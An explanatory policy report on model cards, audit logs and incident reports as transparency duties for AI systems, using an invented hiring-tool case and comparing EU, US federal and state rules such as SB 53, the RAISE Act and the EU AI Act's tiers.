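# Model cards, audit logs and incident reports: layered transparency duties for AI systems

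## What model cards, audit logs and incident reports are

Model cards, audit logs and incident reports are three kinds of record that help people outside an AI company learn what its systems are and how they behave. A model card is a structured document that a developer issues when it releases a model, describing the model's intended uses, data, test results and limits. An audit log is a record that software writes automatically while a system is in use. It lists in time order what the system received, did and produced, so that others can reconstruct events later. A company or user files an incident report to notify an authority or a shared database that an AI system caused harm or nearly did. When governments and researchers ask AI companies for transparency, they mostly ask for one of these records.

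Of the three, only the model card began in AI research. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages, much as electronic components come with datasheets. They objected that people who wanted to use a trained model had no way to find out beforehand where it would fail. They cited commercial face recognition software that made far more errors on darker-skinned women, a flaw discovered only after companies had begun using the software. They named seven groups of readers, including engineers, policymakers and "impacted individuals", and hoped the last group would use the card to pursue remedies. Developers of large systems now often publish a longer document, called a system card, which also covers the safeguards around the model and the safety tests on the whole product.

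Logs and incident reports are older than modern AI. Operators of computer systems have long kept logs to trace faults and intrusions, and US agencies collect reports of aircraft incidents, vaccine reactions and cyberattacks (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*).

The three also have different readers. Anyone can read a published model card. An audit log usually stays with the company that runs the system. Its staff consult the log, and investigators may do so after a complaint or an accident. An incident report goes to an authority, which may share a summary with industry or the public.

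### One hiring tool, three records

An invented case illustrates the division of labour. A software company called Tallis sells a tool that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. The tool uses a general-purpose language model, one able to do many different tasks, which Tallis pays a large AI developer to access. Tallis added its own questions and scoring rules but did not train the model. A regional hospital buys the tool to fill nursing posts. Maria applies, and the hospital turns her down.

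The developer's model card is most useful to Tallis, before it builds anything. Tallis can learn from a good card whether the developer intended the model for decisions about people, which languages the developer tested, and whether error rates differed between men and women. The card can't explain why Maria got a low score, because the developer wrote it months before she applied and knew nothing about Tallis's scoring rules or the hospital.

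Maria does appear in the hospital's audit log. An entry might show when her application arrived, which version of the model processed it, the score for each of her answers, and whether a recruiter opened her file before rejecting her. Someone handling her complaint can use the entry to establish what happened, but it is harder to judge whether it should have happened. A score of 34 out of 100 could reflect a weak application or a defect in the model, and a single entry isn't enough to tell which. If someone with access looks for a pattern across thousands of entries, that might reveal the cause.

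Now suppose Tallis updates the tool, and for three weeks it gives almost no points to anyone who has taken parental leave. The hospital notices and notifies an authority. Its incident report would give the dates, the number of applicants affected, the suspected cause and the steps the hospital took. If two other hospitals send in similar reports, the authority can infer that the fault lies with Tallis rather than with any one employer. If nobody had noticed the failure, there would be no report. A report is also hard to check without logs. Whether the law would require a report for this failure depends on how each statute defines a reportable event.

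### From the developer to the person affected

The chain here runs from the developer of the model to Tallis, the downstream provider that built a product on it, then to the hospital, the deployer that uses the product, and finally to Maria. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, adds a company found in many real chains, one that fine-tunes the model (trains it further on specialised data). One company can also hold several of these roles. In Teichmann's account, information moves along the chain in both directions. A downstream provider like Tallis uses the model card for its own risk assessment, then writes the documentation for the finished system that the deployer relies on. Information from logs goes back up to regulators and the model's developer. Maria receives none of this information unless someone chooses to tell her or the law requires it.

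Different parties need to know different things about an AI system, so one document will not serve them all. In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) studied a municipality that was assessing a real AI interview tool before adopting it. They interviewed staff, mapped how information moved through the hiring process, and listed 24 questions that five kinds of people could legitimately ask, including candidates, recruiters and appeals assessors. Only five of the questions concern the design of the process, such as which criteria apply, and a document written in advance could answer those. The researchers tied nine of the questions, at least in part, to preserved logs. For instance, an appeals assessor needs to know whether recruiters followed the designed procedure in the case at hand. The researchers compare the two kinds of access to a manual and live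 gauges. An operator needs the manual to understand the gauges but cannot get the current reading from it.

They also modelled three ways of fitting the same tool into the municipality's process. In the lightest version, the tool only collected applications and filtered out people who lacked a mandatory qualification, and staff assessed everyone else. In the heaviest, the tool's ranking decided who reached an interview, and no human looked at the candidates below the cut-off. The vendor's documentation of the tool could be identical in both versions, even though a rejected candidate's position would be very different. This is one case, the researchers chose its questions as illustrations, and Brännström co-owns the firm that carried out the assessment. However, the point about the cut-off follows from where the tool sits in the process and does not depend on the researchers' judgment.

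Confidentiality also means that different readers receive different information. The EU has a voluntary code of practice that helps developers of general-purpose models comply with its AI Act, and the code's *Model Documentation Form* shows who may receive each item. The European Commission's AI Office can ask for the exact number of parameters, the numerical values that a model acquires in training, while national authorities and downstream companies get only a range. Authorities can also ask how the developer dealt with bias in the training data, but the developer need not volunteer this to downstream companies, so Tallis would have to request it even though it would be useful to them. Under the code's *Transparency Chapter*, developers who sign promise downstream companies further information where they need it to understand the model and meet their own legal duties, normally within 14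 days. Signatories need only consider publishing information for the public. *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, similarly recommended sharing some information with everyone and reserving sensitive material for groups that could be trusted to protect it.

These documents may also be hard for non-specialists to understand. One participant in the interviews for *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) called the standard card "fantastic for an engineer" but was unsure what the engineer's client would need. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on AI policy. Only 28% of the users felt that current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of the builders and 49% of the policy group. The researchers recruited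 partly through their own contacts, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The three groups largely agreed on what transparency is for, above all accuracy and privacy, but differed much more in how far they could find the features they considered important. This suggests that the problem has more to do with who helped design the documents than with conflicting wishes.

### Transparency, explanation and auditing

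Transparency here means making information available, whereas explaining a decision means giving one person the reasons for one outcome in terms she can follow. Maria, for example, might be told that she scored low because the tool found no evidence of ward experience in her answers. EU law treats the two separately. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) distinguishes the information that providers owe deployers, under rules that will apply to stand-alone hiring tools in December 2027, from the explanations that affected people can claim. Existing model cards offer little help with explanations. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) compared cards with ethics guidelines and found nothing in any of the cards on justifying decisions to people who are not AI experts.

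Even an honest explanation depends on records. Brännström and colleagues found that the municipality's vendor sent a minority of candidates to outside human scorers, while recruiters saw only the scores and not where they came from. The human scorers took a candidate's earlier answers into account, whereas the software judged each answer alone. A recruiter who attributed a human score to the AI would have been wrong and had no way of knowing it. After the assessment, the vendor had to disclose which candidates people had scored. The municipality also had few records of its own meetings beyond personal notes, so it introduced new logging routines for them.

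An auditor, by contrast, examines a system or the company behind it against some standard and reaches a verdict, using model cards, audit logs and incident reports as evidence. The term "audit log" can be confusing because it means a log that makes an audit possible. A company can keep a perfect one for years without anyone auditing it.

### Sorting the duties

Duties to keep these records come from many places, and a grid helps to sort them. The columns are the three types of record, and the rows are three layers: a universal minimum, the small set of disclosures that every covered developer would have to make wherever it operates; local requirements, which one jurisdiction or sector adds; and the specific records that companies write and keep. The example below fills in one cell.

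| | Model card | Audit log | Incident report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal minimum | | | |
| Local requirements | | EU: deployers of high-risk systems, hiring tools among them, must keep the logs for at least six months | |
| Specific records | | | |

For the hospital, the cell above this one would hold any logging duty that applied in every country, and the cell below would hold the log file containing Maria's application. The grid is only a way of sorting, and no statute uses it. The top row is currently more a proposal and a pattern of overlap between laws than a binding rule.

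*Towards AI Transparency and Accountability* (Buckley, Byrne and colleagues, 2023) develops the idea of a common base with local additions. It proposes a worldwide data format for information about AI systems, which each jurisdiction could extend. For example, a hiring tool could appear in several countries' public registers under one shared identifier, while each register required different test results, such as how strongly race influences the tool's output. The model comes from finance, where companies in many countries file accounts in XBRL, a common digital format that allows for national variations. But financial accounts had settled conventions long before XBRL, and there are far fewer for measuring an AI system's fairness or safety.

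### Why disclosure should be a duty

Companies have mostly decided for themselves what to release. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found in February 2026 that most efforts to manage the risks of general-purpose AI were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to turn some practices into law.

The California report gives the main argument for going further. Governor Gavin Newsom requested it in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced models. In the report, Bommasani and colleagues argue that frontier companies know more than anyone else about what their models can do and how they go wrong. Legislators need that information to write rules that fit the risks, but commercial pressure can discourage companies from sharing it. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want policy to begin by requiring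 companies to publish information under clear standards.

The histories of the tobacco and oil industries support the case. Tobacco companies stressed doubt in public about the harms of smoking, while their own research confirmed them. The first US regulation, in 1966, produced a single line on the packet, and much of the internal evidence came out only through lawsuits that ended in a settlement in 1998. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, while the company called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues add that they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies. The caveat is fair, because two notorious cases show the harm concealment can do but are little evidence of how common it is. But the argument does not depend on bad faith, because a legislature cannot use evidence that stays inside a company, whatever the reason.

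Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored major developers on what they made public. The average score was 31% for measures against risk and 15% for the effects of models once in use. The second figure may partly reflect ignorance rather than secrecy, since a developer often cannot see what happens in a hospital that gets its model through several intermediaries. Bommasani and colleagues recognise that developers can disclose only what they know, which is one reason they also call for outside evaluation and incident reporting. An incident report can create evidence that no developer had, whereas a model card publishes evidence the developer already has.

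Disclosure rules are also suitable when nobody is sure how large the risks are. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait. A duty to disclose commits a government to fairly little and produces some of the evidence for deciding whether to do more.

There are serious objections to disclosure duties. Disclosure can expose trade secrets or security weaknesses, it costs money, and in the United States a duty to publish may count as compelled speech under the First Amendment. Bommasani and colleagues answer that companies already produce much of the information for internal use, that sensitive items can go to the government alone, and that courts are more likely to uphold a duty limited to plain facts. These replies are reasonable for test results and safety procedures,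 but less convincing for the details of a dangerous capability, where even a factual description may help an attacker. Other critics fear "transparency washing", in which companies publish a great deal and change nothing. Tobacco companies misled the public even after the evidence was out, and Bommasani and colleagues concede that disclosure alone neither compensates anyone nor prevents the next failure. They therefore want independent parties to verify what companies disclose.

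## The universal minimum

No treaty or legislature has created a universal minimum, but governments have written enough rules of their own to build one from. One way is to keep only the duties that all existing regimes share. The other is to agree on a common format with a field for everything any government might ask for, and let each government choose which fields to require.

### What three regimes share

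The table applies both methods to California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which all concern developers of the most capable models. The entries are simplified from *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, and the eight duties are only a selection. A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it will assess and limit severe risks.

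| Duty | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | yes | yes | yes |
| Assess the risk of weapons and cyberattacks | yes | yes | yes |
| Report incidents to an authority | yes | yes | yes |
| Report within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | yes | yes | no |
| Protect whistleblowers | yes | no | yes |
| Have outsiders evaluate the model | no | no | yes, with exceptions |
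| Assess risks to society, such as mass manipulation | no | no | yes |
| Report violations of fundamental rights | no | no | yes |
| Total | 5 | 4 | 7 |

All three regimes share three of the eight duties, but their common duty to report incidents is weaker than the table suggests. New York gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, California normally gives 15 days, and the EU code allows between two and 15 days depending on the harm. The shared minimum is therefore a report within 15 days, and only for events that all three count as incidents.

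Adding a regime to the comparison can shrink the set of duties common to all of them but never enlarge it, so the most lenient jurisdiction effectively sets the minimum. A bill pending in Michigan, for example, would let developers decide whether and how to report incidents. If it passed and Michigan were added to the comparison, incident reporting would no longer be a common duty.

The union, which imposes every duty found in any jurisdiction, has the opposite problem. A developer active only in New York would go from four duties to eight. One of the new duties would be outside evaluation, which New York's legislators included in an early version of their bill but removed after fierce opposition. They are unlikely to accept a global rule that restores it.

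With a common format, each duty becomes a field in a shared form. The New York developer fills in four fields. A developer active in all three places fills in eight, instead of the 16 (5 + 4 + 7) that separate forms would require. This is the largest possible saving, because it assumes that one answer satisfies every authority. Where laws define an incident differently, the form needs several fields instead of one.

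CSIS found four duties common to all nine sets of rules: developers must write a safety framework, publish at least a redacted version, assess their models' risks and take measures against those risks. This common core is real, but it would mean more if all nine were laws. Six are state bills, one of which the governor vetoed and two of which had not passed by June 2026. The others are the EU code, commitments AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and a proposal by Anthropic.

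Many people also worked on several of these documents. Rishi Bommasani, for instance, co-wrote the California report and was vice-chair of the EU code's working group on transparency. The same few companies commented on nearly all of them. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence that these are the right duties than if nine legislatures had arrived at them separately. CSIS calls the shared measures the "minimum common denominator" that the parties would accept, and found that bills tended to lose their most controversial provisions as they advanced.

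### A common format with local fields

Buckley and colleagues worked out the common format in more detail in their proposal for an open global standard, first published in 2023 and since revised. They don't believe a single global regulation is viable, so they separate the technical format from the law. A new international foundation would maintain the format. Each jurisdiction's own AI office would decide which systems to cover, which fields to make compulsory, what to add and how much the public may see. Developers would register with these offices, which would share key information so that nobody had to enter it twice.

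The foundation would also oversee identifiers for companies and AI systems. They would be patterned on the codes that identify companies in financial markets, which an international body oversees and local bodies administer. An authority could use the identifiers to trace a product like Tallis's hiring tool back to the language model it is built on.

Local rules could then conflict without breaking the standard. If one country required developers of hiring tools to publish test results by race, and its neighbour forbade them to collect data on race, the first country's office would switch on the field for those results and the neighbour's office would leave it off.

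The format also makes systems easier to compare if developers measure them in the same way. Buckley and colleagues illustrate this with two invented hiring systems in the same register. An applicant's race affects the outcome directly in one system and through zip code in the other. Readers can see the difference because both developers measured how strongly each input influenced the result. New York City already requires employers to publish a yearly bias audit of their hiring tools, but the results are on separate websites and the law does little to help anyone compare them.

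A common format should outlast changes of government better than a fixed list of duties. Of the seven regimes that Buckley and colleagues compare, two have already ended: the 2023 US executive order on AI was revoked, and Canada's proposed AI and Data Act lapsed. Under a common format, the offices would switch off some fields and keep the rest.

The proposal doesn't set an actual minimum. Each office decides which fields are compulsory, so an office could make none compulsory and still comply with the standard. A universal minimum would need a few fields that no office can make optional, and governments would have to negotiate these much as they would negotiate an intersection. They could keep this set small because every other field would still have a standard definition and a place in the form.

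Buckley and colleagues also expect the public to help with enforcement. They point to crash-test programmes for new cars, where manufacturers compete for good ratings and some submitted anti-lock brakes for testing before regulators required them. Car buyers understand and care about crash safety, but it is less obvious that they would choose a language model by its fairness score. Companies can also cheat, as Volkswagen did on emissions tests, so Buckley and colleagues would have the offices test AI systems on data that the developers have never seen.

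### How much governments have asked for

Knowing what governments have required so far makes it easier to choose the locked fields. In *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) checked six major policies, as they stood on 1 February 2024, for each of the 100 indicators in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The indicators cover the data, labour and computing power used to build a model, the model's properties, and its use after release.

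| Policy | Status in February 2024 | Indicators covered, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | mandatory, negotiated but not yet in force | 30 |
| US AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | mandatory, only a bill | 20 |
| G7 code of conduct | voluntary | 12 |
| Canada's code of conduct | voluntary | 9 |
| White House commitments of 2023 | voluntary | 7 |
| US executive order on AI | mandatory, in effect | 5 |

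Of the 100 indicators, 57 appeared in none of the six policies, and the policies overlapped little on the other 43. The most widely shared items, such as descriptions of a model's limitations and of the measures against its risks, appeared in five policies. The researchers list no item that appeared in all six, so a list of items common to all of them would have been empty or nearly so. Twelve items, including energy use and development time, appeared only in the EU Act.

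The number 57 comes from comparing the policies with a list that several of the same researchers had drawn up earlier. A government may have good reasons not to ask for everything on that list. The list also left out incident reporting, which both the EU and Canada asked for.

The vagueness of the policies may matter more than the missing items. The policies called for a description of risks, for example, without defining a risk or stating how precise any figures should be. Bommasani and colleagues illustrate the problem with a comparison on a standard test. Google gave Gemini 32 worked examples and prompted it to reason step by step, then compared its score with one GPT-4 had achieved with five examples and no such prompting. Both scores could be validly reported as a "test result", but a reader who compared them would be misled. A minimum therefore has to specify the method as well as the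 topic.

Much has changed since February 2024. The EU adopted its AI Act that year, and its code of practice now includes a form with defined fields. The US executive order is no longer in force. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. More disclosure is now compulsory, but the state laws probably fill few of the 57 gaps, because they mainly address catastrophic risks, whereas the older policies were weakest on data, labour and computing power.

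### What belongs in the minimum

*Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* (2024), from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, examined documents instead of indicators. It compared eight frameworks and found that they most often mentioned technical documentation, instructions for use, dataset information, and incident reports. Most of the frameworks gave little detail about what these documents should contain.

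A good model card could hold the main points of the first three documents. The list doesn't include audit logs, and none of the four duties that CSIS found in all nine sets of rules concerns them. A minimum based only on overlap would include a model card and possibly an incident report, but no log. That minimum would be of little use to the applicant Maria, whose case depended on what the hospital's log contained.

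These comparisons suggest a fairly short set of locked fields. A model card would need an identifier for the developer and the model, the intended uses and known limitations, the main risks tested, how each was tested, and the safeguards in place. An incident report would need the same identifier, the date, what happened and who was harmed. The shared identifier matters most, because without it an authority in one country cannot connect an incident with a card that the developer filed in another. Since there is so little agreement on logs, governments could begin by requiring companies to state whether they keep them and for how long.

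Governments would also have to agree on who is covered. Partnership on AI wanted them to settle this early, because identical duties do not amount to a universal minimum if the EU applies them to many more models than California does.

### The nearest existing candidates

The G7 code of conduct, issued in October 2023 as part of the Hiroshima AI Process, comes closest to a universal minimum in its ambitions. Under the code, developers of the most advanced systems should prepare technical documentation, instructions for use and transparency reports with "meaningful information". Partnership on AI urged the G7 to specify the form and content of these documents. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, opened a reporting framework for the code. Companies answer a common questionnaire about how they apply the code, and the OECD publishes their answers. This has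 some of the advantages of a common format, but participation is voluntary, and companies answer largely in their own words, which makes comparison difficult.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard from two international standards bodies. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) describes it as the first standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies and procedures by which an organisation governs its use of AI. It is voluntary unless a law or a customer requires it. Companies can pay an auditor to certify that they meet it.

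Agarwal and Nene place standards in the second of five layers, below laws and above assessment procedures, measuring tools and certification. A law might require fairness in hiring tools, and a standard might require the vendor to have a process for checking it, but somebody still has to define the test and the acceptable result. A hospital that buys from a certified vendor can be fairly confident that the vendor has procedures, though it doesn't learn how often the tool makes mistakes. ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard, therefore works better as a minimum for how companies manage AI than for what they disclose.

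The White House Accord is the newest candidate, with the strongest political backing. President Trump and six companies, including Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the commitments are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and board oversight. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) calls the signatories' promise "morally binding". Basu (2026) less respectfully summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

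The White House was considering whether to turn the Accord into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). It has since given developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The Accord still falls short as a universal minimum. It covers six companies, all of them American, and the reported commitments are about how those companies check themselves, so a signatory could keep every promise without publishing anything new.

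### Floor or ceiling

A legislature that adopts a minimum must also decide whether local governments may require more. If the national rule replaces local rules, which American lawyers call pre-emption, the minimum is also the maximum. Much of the political argument in the United States is about this choice, and people who broadly agree on what should be disclosed can still disagree completely about pre-emption.

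Those who want a ceiling stress the cost of complying with many different laws. Perault, in *AI Model Facts*, makes this case for Andreessen Horowitz, a firm that invests in AI startups and would profit from lighter duties on them. A large company can spread the cost of compliance over thousands of lawyers, he argues, while a startup may not have a single one. He proposes a short label with six items:

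- the date at which the model's training data ends
- the release date
- the supported languages
- the location of the company's headquarters
- links to the terms of service
- results on well-established tests

Only developers of base models would have to publish the label, so Tallis would not have to publish one for a model it did not train. Anything beyond the six items would be voluntary.

Perault also makes a constitutional argument. US courts readily accept compulsory commercial disclosures if they are "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not unduly burdensome. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that companies assess how their services might harm children, partly because it made them give opinions. Perault reads the ruling as applying even when only the government sees the assessment. If he is right, the ruling weakens the California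 report's reply that companies could give sensitive information to the government alone. A duty to predict catastrophic risks would be more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge than a duty to report past incidents.

The label would be cheap to produce and mostly uncontroversial, but it would add little. Companies already publish much of the information, and the label includes nothing on safeguards, dangerous capabilities or incidents. Tallis could find out which languages the model supports, but not whether its error rates differ between men and women, unless a standard test happened to cover that. The argument about startups is also weak against the state laws on frontier models, whose heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It is stronger against broader disclosure laws that exempt nobody.

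Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects to a thin national rule for the opposite reason, that it would require too little. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, published in November 2025, calls California's law a good first step but lists several gaps. The law provides no systematic way to verify that companies keep their commitments. A company can commit to almost nothing, and can abandon a commitment by publishing a new policy. SB 53 also does not require developers to reduce a catastrophic risk they discover in a model already in use.

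ARI's best argument is that Congress may need years to amend a statute, even when its members agree that they should. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can probably update SB 53 when the technology changes. The same text could therefore be tolerable in California but harmful as a federal ceiling, because it would go out of date while states were forbidden to improve on it. The objection is much weaker if the text is only a federal floor, because states could still add to it.

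Later events support ARI on this point, though not all of its examples. It praised New York's RAISE Act for barring the release of models that pose unreasonable risks, but CSIS reports that New York dropped that provision from the final text. Illinois, by contrast, made outside audits compulsory after California and New York had both decided against them. If Congress had made SB 53 the national ceiling in 2025, Illinois could not have tried this, and nobody would find out whether such audits work.

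The complaint about cost is largely about inconsistency, so a compromise is possible. Congress could require every state to use the same definitions, identifiers and form, but let each state require more fields. Companies would avoid most of the duplicated paperwork, though they would still have to pay to produce the additional information. The compromise would not satisfy those who think states should not regulate frontier models at all.

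In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and dropped it. That December, an executive order set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which combined disclosure duties for large developers with a three-year ban on state laws about the development of AI models. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The ban would probably not have helped a company like Tallis much, since laws on hiring tools concern the use of AI, not its development.

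In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. The bill would require model cards, independent audits and incident reports under uniform national standards, and its sponsors presented it as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A Senate draft in September went further. It would have let the government block unsafe models, imposed a duty of care on AI companies and overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

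By early December, the leading proposals treated federal law as a minimum. Hashim and colleagues compared Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with two new proposals, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act, and found that none would pre-empt stronger state laws. They called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable", though Congress has passed none of the three. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

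On 7 December, California legislators introduced AB 1, a bill that would have state-assigned evaluators examine large frontier developers and would let Cal OES, the state's emergency office, order a company to suspend a model. These provisions would supply the verification and emergency powers that ARI had found missing from SB 53. The Great American AI Act is still a draft, and Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that it could conflict with some of California's new proposals if Congress adopted it as written. Under the three December proposals, California could keep any requirements stricter than the federal ones.

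## What the EU, US states and other jurisdictions add

Congress has not set minimum requirements or limited what states can require, so a company's duties depend on where it does business. The EU's AI Act covers the most companies. Some of its duties apply to anyone who offers a chatbot, and the heaviest apply to sensitive uses such as hiring. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois apply only to developers of the largest models. They require model cards and incident reports but not audit logs.

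Legislators mostly decide whom to cover based on how much computation went into training a model or what people use the finished system for. Training computation, counted in arithmetic operations, is a rough measure of what a model can do. A computation test is easy to apply before release, but it misses a small model that makes hiring decisions. A test based on use would cover that model, but somebody has to classify every product.

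### The EU's tiers

The AI Act uses both tests, and one company can owe duties in several tiers at once.

| Tier | Test | Applies from | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain systems (Article 50) | what the system does, such as chatting or generating images | 2 August 2026 | notices and labels, none of the three records |
| All general-purpose models (Article 53) | in practice, more than 10^23 operations | 2 August 2025 | documentation similar to a model card |
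| Models with systemic risk (Article 55) | more than 10^25 operations, or designation | 2 August 2025 | the same, plus incident reports |
| High-risk systems | a listed sensitive use, or a safety role in a regulated product | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for products | documentation, audit logs and incident reports |

Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, a company that provides a chatbot must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a way software can detect, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), generative systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to begin marking their output.

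Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The threshold of 10^23 operations, which CSIS cites, comes from the Commission's guidelines, not the Act. Providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform downstream companies, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of free and open-source models have only the last two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Tallis has no duties under this article because it did not train a model. It could have become a provider by fine-tuning one heavily, but the guidelines set the threshold at about a third of the computation used to train the original model, which few companies of its size would reach.

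The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and the EU can designate smaller models too. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted about 15 models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations in May 2026, and only three above 10^26: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. The real numbers are probably higher, because leading developers rarely publish how much computation they used to train their newest models. By these estimates, the EU's threshold would cover about 18 models, while the US states' threshold of 10^26 would cover three.

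Whether a system is high-risk depends instead on its use. The Act lists eight sensitive areas, including education, law enforcement, migration and employment, the last of which covers Tallis's hiring tool. Other systems are high-risk because they protect safety in a regulated product such as a medical device or a lift. A provider can avoid the classification for a listed use if its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only sorts files, but the provider must document that judgment and register the system. The exception does not apply to any system that profiles people, so Tallis could not use it.

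This is the only EU tier that requires all three records, and it binds deployers such as Maria's hospital as well as providers.

### Which EU deadlines moved

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for products. Days before the first deadline, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both dates because the technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise companies were behind schedule. Some papers from 2026 still give the old dates. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide, lists the old and new dates side by side, and anything written before 27 July 2026 needs checking against the new ones.

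For many systems, the delay will extend beyond the new dates. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin must comply only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption covers every copy of the same design, so if Tallis sells its tool to one hospital before December 2027, it can keep selling that design to others without taking on the high-risk duties. Few software companies leave a product unchanged for long, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on which updates count as significant. The update that penalised parental leave would have been a good test case. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, which would include Tallis's tool if it sells to public hospitals.

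Makers of regulated products may have fewer duties, in addition to more time to meet them. By August 2027 the Commission must identify where existing product law already protects people as well as the AI Act does. It can then limit the Act's requirements for those products, including those on documentation and logs.

Article 73, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, formally kept the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. The European Union deferred only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. White & Case also describes the deferral as limited to Chapter III, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) treats every date that the amendment does not address as unchanged.

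But Article 73 applies to almost nothing yet. It binds providers of high-risk systems, and the amendment deferred Section 1 of Chapter III, which defines high-risk systems. The exemption for older systems also extends beyond Chapter III, leaving them subject to little more than the Act's bans on prohibited practices. If Tallis's tool harmed applicants today, the company would probably have no duty to report the harm under Article 73.

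On the most plausible reading of the Act, incident reporting for high-risk systems will begin in earnest in December 2027 and August 2028. A lawyer could argue that the reporting duty already applies, because the Act defines high-risk systems even though the duties in Chapter III have not begun. But then a provider would have to report failures more than a year before it had to keep the logs that might explain them. The amendment also suggests that legislators saw the duties as a package, because it tells the Commission to copy the substance of Article 73 into machinery law, together with the other high-risk requirements, by August 2028. The later dates don't apply to developers of models with systemic risk, whose duty to report comes from Article 55 and is already in force.

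### What signing the EU code brings

Articles 53 and 55 are short and general. The code of practice turns them into detailed commitments in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A developer that doesn't sign the code must still comply with both articles and show the AI Office in another way that it does.

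Signing a code of practice gives a developer a recognised way to demonstrate compliance. Following an official "harmonised" standard gives stronger protection under EU product law, because authorities then presume that the company complies. The EU confirmed in the 2026 amendment that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". It also removed the Commission's power to approve the code through a formal legal act. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes its conclusion, and developers can rely on a code it finds adequate.

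In return for this predictability, signatories accept some duties that the Act does not contain. The clearest example is outside evaluation. According to CSIS, the Act treats it as a valuable option, whereas the code requires it unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators. Companies complained that this went beyond the law. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the code's working group on technical risk mitigation, was among the researchers who insisted that developers should not be left to judge their own models.

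In the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta thereby avoided the code's requirement for outside evaluators, but it must still provide documentation and incident reports.

### Three US states

The three state laws on frontier models share most of their wording. The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315.

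| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | model trained with more than 10^26 operations | same | same |
| Large frontier developer | annual revenue above $500 million as well | same | same |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for the safety framework and audits |
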